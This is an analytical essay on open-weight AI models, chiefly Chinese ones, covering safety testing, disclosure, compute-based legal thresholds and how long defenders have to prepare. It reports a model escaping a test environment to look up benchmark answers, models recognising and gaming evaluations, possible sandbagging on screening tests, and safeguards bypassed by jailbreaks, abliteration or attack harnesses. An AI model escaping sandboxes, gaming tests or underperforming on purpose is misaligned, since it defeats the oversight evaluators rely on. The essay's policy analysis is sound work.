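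A longer interval between releases would by itself increase the lag. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and each new model from one company is four months behind on the day it appears. If the company releases a model every six months, its best model is 4 to 10 months behind, or 7 on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag is 4 to 16 months, or 10 on average. Other open-weight developers would fill some of the gaps, unless the same rule slowed them too.

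Developers can partly get around a shortage of computing power by improving models they already have. Z.ai did this twice in 2026. GLM-5.3 reused the base of GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger, but nobody outside the company had confirmed this by the end of November. Reinforcement learning at this scale also still needs many chips.

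Small groups need far less computing power than the chip rule targets, and their models can learn from open-weight Chinese teachers, as SU-01 did, instead of American ones. The restrictions could still slow these groups by delaying new base models and better teachers, but they can keep training with any model already released.

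## Who tested these models and what the rules required

Dangerous-capability tests measure what harmful tasks a language model can do, while refusal tests count how often it declines harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can train refusals away, so a good refusal score is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Many developers have published neither kind of result, though they may have tested privately.

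### What the large developers published

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results appeared by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The count gives minor variants the same weight as flagships, so it is a rough guide to how companies treat their strongest models.

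The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers flagship models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The table gives each company's overall score out of 4.3, its grade for risk assessment, and the subjects on which it had reported dangerous-capability results for its flagship model.

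| Company | Model | Overall score | Risk assessment | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | C+ | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming, manipulation |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | C+ | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C+ | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming, manipulation |
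| Meta | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research and loss of control |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 0.88 | F | None in detail |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | F | None |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | D- | Biology and chemistry, hacking, deception |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.47 | F | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F | None |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 describes the kind of testing that the companies in the lower rows left out. OpenAI asked the model three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and compared the answers with those of 12 scientists with doctorates. It ran the model 16 times on each of 15 simulated networks. It also gave outside testers a version that refused less often, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

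The leaders' testing also had gaps. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for these models, which is a controlled experiment that tests whether people with the model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Anthropic had run such trials for the earlier Opus 4.6. None of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders did not test GPT-5.5 until after a period of broad use inside the company.

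The institute relied largely on public documents and a survey that only five companies answered, and it acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Its grades also partly reflect its own views, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. These problems have little effect on the last column of the table, which records only whether results were public. Mistral is French, so the failure to publish results is not limited to Chinese companies.

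### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot

DeepSeek's first account of R1, in January 2025, contained no dangerous-capability tests. The version that *Nature* published in September added a safety section, in which DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into producing dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that others can fine-tune a public model to remove its protections. The accompanying tests measured how R1 responded to harmful requests, in many languages and under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), but did not measure how much R1 could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's, and considerably better with an external filter, which people who download the weights do not have to run.

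The same month, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had completed an unpublished evaluation of frontier risks, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper could not establish when the evaluation took place or what it covered, and DeepSeek did not comment. The report is a reason not to conclude that DeepSeek did no testing, but unpublished results cannot warn anyone outside the company. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, offered an explanation for the secrecy. She said American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money, while a Chinese company that admits to risks may have trouble with regulators and investors.

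The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, and Alibaba did not answer its survey. This lack of information matters most to small groups, because most of them built on Qwen models. The institute's reviewers did credit Alibaba with being fairly open about the model's tendency to misbehave, but that is separate from what the model could do if someone misused it.

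Z.ai has changed the most. The Index records that the company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations. Z.ai also published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, as a measure of the model's quality, not its risk. It reported no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later, it published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for safety reasons. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news summary, quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The summary also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added, including systems to screen requests and monitor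 the model's work.

Those protections appear to be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could usually bypass them with simple techniques. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison with Claude needs outside confirmation.

Moonshot is missing from the Index, but in October 2026 it published an unusually informative in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want the open release to extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the test results.

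| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3's. The cuts reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or a sixth. Moonshot chose and marked the tasks itself, so the scores cannot be compared with anyone else's. But because it tested the model with and without the cuts, outsiders could see how little the precaution achieved, which no refusal score could have shown. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI could accelerate hacking.

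### The small groups

The s1, Sky-T1, LIMO and TinyZero releases reported scores on mathematics, code, science questions or puzzles, but no tests of dangerous capabilities. The developers may have tried some harmful requests informally, but they published nothing about it.

The developers had an obvious reason not to test these models. A 32-billion-parameter model that was good at contest mathematics was still well behind the leading models in general ability, and the leading companies had already tested those. Serious testing would also have cost far more than training. The computing time for s1's well-known run was worth about $21, less than a biologist would charge to read the model's answers for an hour. The first argument has a weakness, because a specialised student model can outperform its teacher on a narrow skill, as Hugging Face found in programming contests.

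### Tests by outsiders in China

Much of the public evidence about these models comes from outside evaluators. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the broadest early study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covers 18 models, including DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 and May 2025 update of R1, several Qwen models, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each kind of risk, the laboratory defined a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which a developer should suspend development or release.

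No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for scheming or for self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other machines without human help. Most models crossed it for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it, and said that a firmer answer would need more detailed work on how an attacker might use them. Its biological tests covered hazardous knowledge and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

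The 18 models that an outside laboratory tested included Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was the student model for s1, Sky-T1 and LIMO, and QwQ-32B, which was the teacher for OpenThinker3. The laboratory did not test the cheap copies made with these models. It tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct six months after the s1 group had fine-tuned it.

Concordia AI, which helped write the framework behind the Shanghai study, has monitored frontier models since late 2025. It runs standard tests of hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control on models that are already public, and compares their abilities with their safeguards. The results can show a trend across many developers, but they come too late to influence whether a developer releases the tested model.

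ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. CAICT assessed 15 models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but mostly did not say which model got which rating. This makes the results less useful to anyone trying to avoid the high-risk models. The assessment also concerned the safety of models that write code, a narrower subject than dangerous capabilities.

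In the same report, CAICT describes a Chinese reasoning model, again unnamed, whose rate of harmful output under deliberate provocation tripled. CAICT and the financial company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning traces touched on sensitive categories. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July 2026. Taking part earns a certificate but is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

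### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. The assessment measured the model's ability and tested when the model would refuse to help.

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious hacking requests, such as sabotage and evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. These tasks did not state a criminal purpose, so the refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded rather than on what the work could be used for.

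GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were right, so the result does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

The comparison with American models needs some care because the test conditions differed. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's external filters, but tested the American models with their filters on. An attacker would face the same conditions, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 but can reach the American models only through their makers' services. The comparison may still be unfair to the version that Z.ai hosts. However, CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts. A user can also edit the weights to remove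 refusals altogether, a technique known as abliteration.

CAISI usually publishes its assessments after a model's weights have been released. Its results on Kimi K2 Thinking included the model's downloads over its first month, which were a tenth of R1's in its first month. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. Developers of closed models can respond to a late finding by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

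Kimi K3 was an exception. CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch but before Moonshot released the weights, according to TechInformed. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the test network, but Moonshot released the weights anyway. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more reliably than GLM-5.2. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up the answers to a benchmark online, according to Constantin. The institutes' July assessment had concentrated on hacking, so an early test can still miss other worrying behaviour.

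### Which laws apply

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit the model's full abilities and, with some exceptions, to give qualified outsiders access for testing. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from its systemic-risk duties.

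A model above the 10²⁵ figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the figure based on its abilities or reach. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Models on the European market before August 2025, including the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

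The Commission's guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, modifiers take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they cannot find out the original figure, they use a third of the legal threshold instead.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. All developers of such models must publish a basic report when they release one. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators.

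New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was amended to have much the same requirements as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in December 2026. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That clause was an early attempt to deal with copying, but s1 cost a tiny fraction of that sum, and DeepSeek's entire reasoning training for R1 cost about a seventeenth of it. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

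A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China must register it and assess its security before launch. Violations of the relevant laws can carry penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The standard that companies use for the assessment deals mainly with prohibited content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. As of mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covered frontier risks.

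Two Chinese policy documents address dangerous AI capabilities, but neither is binding. The second version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for regular tests for loss of control and names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a concern. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with such weapons as high-risk abilities, but the tests it prescribes mostly cover cyberattacks. According to ChinAI's summary of his views, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that Chinese regulation of frontier models does not require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

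### How much computing power the models used

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and data. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

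6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

For R1's reasoning training, chip time is a better starting point. An H800 or H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume that the chips achieved 40% of this, which is good for pre-training and probably too high for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours then come to

147,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ operations

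The true figure was probably much lower. R1-Zero's run, which accounts for most of those hours, produced about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens and each token took ten operations per active parameter, the run would have used about 2 × 10²² operations. The ten operations cover generating the token, comparing it with the reference copy and training on it.

s1's fine-tuning took 6.9 GPU-hours, or about 10¹⁹ operations by the same method used for R1. The model it started from, Qwen2.5-32B, had already been trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

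Two larger models help show the scale of training in 2026. Z.ai reports that GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, and its training token count in the table is an assumed 30 trillion, about twice DeepSeek-V3's.

| Training | Operations | Share of EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
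| s1, fine-tuning only | 10¹⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| R1, reasoning training only | At most 2.1 × 10²³ | 2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| V3 and R1 together | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 4% |
| GLM-5, pre-training | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, pre-training (assumed data) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 190% | 19% |

R1 falls well below both the European and Californian thresholds, even with its base model included. Kimi K3.1 Pro very probably exceeds the European threshold, since pre-training on 16 trillion tokens would be enough, only slightly more than DeepSeek used in 2024. It would need 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold through pre-training alone. Moonshot also did a great deal of further training. The exact amount is unknown, but it would have to use several times as much computing power as the assumed pre-training for the model to reach California's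 threshold.

GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated in September as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, might not be presumed to pose a systemic risk under European rules. It shares its base with GLM-5.2, and if that base is GLM-5's, the later training would have had to use another 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach the European threshold, about as much as all of V3's pre-training. Z.ai would be exempt from California's main duties in any case, because its revenue is far below the state's limit.

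None of the cheap copies used enough compute for the one-third rule to apply. For s1, the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100,000 times what the group used. VibeThinker comes closer because its base model is so small, but its training still used only about a tenth of the limit. Even an outside group that carried out all of R1's reasoning training on V3 would have used about 6% of V3's original training compute. It could have used five times as many GPU-hours, worth about $1.5 million at DeepSeek's assumed price, without the rule applying.

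The rule also allows more compute for modifying stronger models. If Moonshot's compute is unknown, someone who modifies the far more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the legal threshold. At the same assumed price, that training would cost about $4.6 million.

### Proposals to change the triggers

Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chip use. But the figure is a poor guide to what a model can do after cheap training.

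One alternative is to base duties on tested ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a possible policy of encouraging open release up to certain capability thresholds and protecting the most advanced models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also compares a model with what is already available. Releasing an open model adds little risk if people can cheaply get the same capabilities elsewhere, but a model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release. The framework also recommends that developers retest after any material change to post-training or tools. This would have covered GLM-5.3, whose new hacking ability came from post-training.

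A rule that makes the duty to test depend on test results is circular, because somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. A short, cheap screening test could solve part of this problem, but a developer could train the model to do badly on it. The framework warns that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also says that most current evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing ones.

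Comparison with existing models has a further weakness. By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so Moonshot could say that its release added nothing new. The next developer can make the same argument about a model that scores slightly higher, and a series of releases could each pass even though their combined effect is large. Comparison with closed models is also misleading, because their developers can block dangerous requests and ban users.

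Another option is to regulate the company, with duties that cover everything it builds. California's revenue test already does this in part. A company could not avoid the rule by splitting its training into small steps or by making its gains in post-training, and the rule could cover models it uses only internally. But revenue is a poor measure of technical ability. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year, and at that rate it would reach about $210 million in 2026, less than half of California's limit. A threshold based on research spending would fit such companies better, though a regulator would find that spending hard to verify abroad. No version of the rule would cover a university group with 16 borrowed chips unless it also covered a very large number of harmless projects.

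The third proposal is to require tests before a developer releases weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every check before release matters more because release is irreversible. OpenAI ran such tests in August 2025 on gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The updated R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. OpenAI therefore provided public evidence about these two Chinese models that their own developers had not, although both were already available to download.

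The delay before releasing weights need not be long. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Outsiders could have tested it in those 12 days, which is enough time for automated hacking tests but not for a controlled laboratory trial with human volunteers. A delay also hurts defenders, who use the same models to find and repair flaws.

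A test before release also cannot cover what others will do with the model later, even if the tester fine-tunes a copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives this as its main reason for treating a comparison at release as incomplete. If the duty to test also applied to small modifications, the thousands of people who publish fine-tuned models would each need to run tests that cost far more than the training.

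The strongest open-weight models come from China, where enforcement is hardest. European and American regulators can fine companies that do business in their markets, but they cannot stop a developer in Beijing from posting files online. Chinese regulators could, and they already require security assessments before a public service launches. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought China might soon change its approach to open weights. The government could add dangerous-capability tests to the existing assessment, or it could tell companies to keep their best models closed. Closing them would cut small groups off from new Chinese base models and teacher models, but models they had already downloaded would keep working.

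## Can testing at a few laboratories still give warning?

Many developers that can now train a reasoning model publish no dangerous-capability tests, and the law requires few of them to. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* took DeepSeek's success as a sign that more groups, including potential adversaries, could build advanced systems with relatively few resources. Applied to early warning, the worry is an argument in four steps:

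1. The world gets a warning only if someone who tests models encounters a dangerous ability before it spreads.
2. Reasoning training is cheap to copy and can greatly increase what a model can do.
3. Many of the developers who copy it publish no tests.
4. So a dangerous ability can spread before anyone has warned of it.

### Objections to each step

Step 1 is slightly too strong, because a warning can come from a forecast. Google's early-warning tests, for example, are meant to flag a model while it is still well short of the danger point. A test can also help after a model's release if attackers need time to use the model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website that uses it. But nobody knows how long such a delay will last, and published weights cannot be withdrawn.

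The weak point of step 2 is that the small groups of 2025 did not show that a few thousand dollars of training can add skill at hacking or biology. Their gains were on mathematics and code, and they used base models that someone else had paid for. The evidence that post-training in general can add such skill is stronger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking without a new base model. But Z.ai is a large company, so its result is weak evidence about what small budgets can achieve. Removing a model's refusals, by contrast, is certainly cheap. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training.

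Step 3 is accurate, but it may not matter much. If a leading company has already tested a stronger model, a weaker copy is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that nobody knows about. The exception is a specialised copy that outperforms its teacher in one field. A warning from one company also doesn't oblige others to act on it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

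The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps, even if they are all true. An ability can spread through untested models without surprising anyone, as long as a developer that tests its models had already reported the ability in one of its own. The argument also needs the premise that developers who don't test sometimes reach an ability first.

### Why large developers usually come first

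Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the main reason to doubt that premise. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f_h converts money into arithmetic operations and depends on the price of hardware. The function f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time, so the same money buys a better model every year.

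The falling cost of training has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders can also do more with their money, so they are the first to build models with new abilities. A new ability therefore appears first at a large developer, then at medium-sized companies, and eventually among individuals.

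The model also gives a rough estimate of the lag. If a leader spends R times as much as a follower, the follower has to wait until efficiency has risen R-fold. If efficiency doubles every d months, the wait is

lag = d × log₂ R

Pilz and colleagues report that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these imply that the performance a dollar buys doubles about every 6.5 months. If R is 10, a low estimate of the ratio of Anthropic's spending on computing power to Z.ai's in 2025, the predicted lag is about 22 months, but the measured lag in hacking is 4 to 7 months.

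Some of this difference may come from the simple model's inputs. Language-model training may be improving faster than image recognition did, and a company's computing budget covers more than training. But the model also assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves, which is false given open weights, published recipes and distillation. Leaders still tend to come first, but by much less than one would expect from their spending.

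Their lead can also shrink when an ability reaches a ceiling. GLM-5.2's near-perfect score on CAISI's mock AIME exam leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. A dangerous ability may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can give complete and correct instructions, a stronger model adds little for an attacker and gives its owner less of an advantage in defence.

The evidence on hacking so far supports Pilz and colleagues. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed.

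### Adaptation buffers

If the leading laboratories reach a dangerous ability first, tests of their models can warn everyone else, who then have until other developers catch up to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most advanced model at any moment needs an enormous computing cluster, which governments can track. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is an example of a fixed level, and it gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares trying to contain it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

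Toner therefore wants society to use the buffer to become harder to harm. For cybersecurity, this could mean helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences and building the newest models into widely used security software. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for the same approach because controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

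Delaying the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping the newest models closed for a while, can lengthen a buffer. Forecasting the ability earlier can also lengthen it, because preparation can then begin before any model has the ability. Toner thought one such buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

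The approach depends on having a useful defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such fields, they think governments may have to restrict an ability before it spreads.

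### How much time the lag leaves

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on four lengths of time:

margin = H + L − T − P

H is the leader's head start, the time between gaining an ability and releasing it to the public. L is the lag between that release and the first open-weight model with the same ability. T is the time the leader takes to test for the ability and disclose it, and P is the time defenders need to prepare. A positive margin means defenders finish preparing before the ability is freely available.

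Suppose disclosure takes one month and preparation takes four. The table uses two lags from the range for hacking.

| Lag | Margin with no head start | Margin with a 3-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | −1 month | 2 months |

With no head start, a 7-month lag gives defenders enough time, but a 4-month lag leaves them a month short. With a three-month head start, the 4-month lag leaves them two months to spare, if the leader discloses the ability promptly. If the leader waits until the public release and then takes another month to disclose it, T rises from one month to four, and defenders are again a month short.

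Delaying a release adds to the margin only if it also slows the follower, for example by depriving it of a teacher model. If the follower would reach the ability on the same date whatever the leader did, a three-month delay raises H by three months and lowers L by the same amount. Testing earlier and disclosing sooner help in either case.

The four months allowed for preparation are an assumption, and probably too short for organisations such as hospitals. If P is 12 months, even a 7-month lag and a 3-month head start leave a three-month shortfall. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

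The best real case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also consider strong at building complete exploits. Defenders therefore had a little over four months, which left almost no margin if they needed four to prepare. They may have had somewhat longer before facing a model as strong as Mythos Preview, because Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview appeared.

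Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the repair reaches users, and publishing the repair can reveal the flaw, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that a user only had to load a web page and the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. A rush to repair software can therefore create many short periods of extra danger.

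We also can't infer from a negative margin how much damage will follow. In early autumn Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little sign of new harm. That was before a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument afterwards but was nervous about it, and wondered whether "fine" was the right word. The October disclosures are hard to interpret because disclosures also rise when defenders find more flaws.

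### When a leader's tests would give no warning

A follower could discover a training method first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that followers have already led in some harmless fields. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored highest at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. A month earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning tests and matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. These leads were narrow. In a dangerous field, finding known security flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the leading American models, but only on the company's own tests. No open-weight model has led in UK AISI's and CAISI's published tests of hacking.

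Small specialised models could also escape notice, because the leading companies design their tests for general-purpose ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed and a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk. They warn that a similarly small model of how viruses interact with their hosts could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Small models can excel in a single field, as VibeThinker did in contest mathematics, but there is no public case of one giving an attacker a dangerous ability before general models did.

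A leading developer may also find an ability and keep it secret. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models. According to Lawfare, rules focused on a model's release miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that companies use only internally. Partial secrecy is common. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.5 broadly inside the company for a period before any outsiders tested it. Outsiders would not know if a developer had kept a dangerous ability completely secret.

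Relying on tests at a few leading laboratories is hardest to defend when those tests miss an ability that someone else later brings out. If the model's weights are already public, everyone can use the new technique at once, so there is no lag before the ability spreads. Toner accepts that the buffer strategy could fail if someone found a way to make already published models much better at hacking.

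Something similar has happened with added software. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, scored nine American and nine Chinese models on their ability to find security flaws and carry out cyberattacks. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the results, gives Claude Mythos 80 points and Claude Sonnet 13. But when Booz Allen connected Sonnet to an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

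Post-training produced a similar surprise in GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, but a large company did that training. No published case shows a small group bringing out a dangerous ability that earlier tests had missed. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because the small groups did not look for such abilities.

Tests are also becoming easier to fool, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. An alarming result from a leading laboratory is therefore much more informative than a reassuring one.

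### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The clearest recent example of leading laboratories giving the first warning came on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had existed all along because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, were unaffected.

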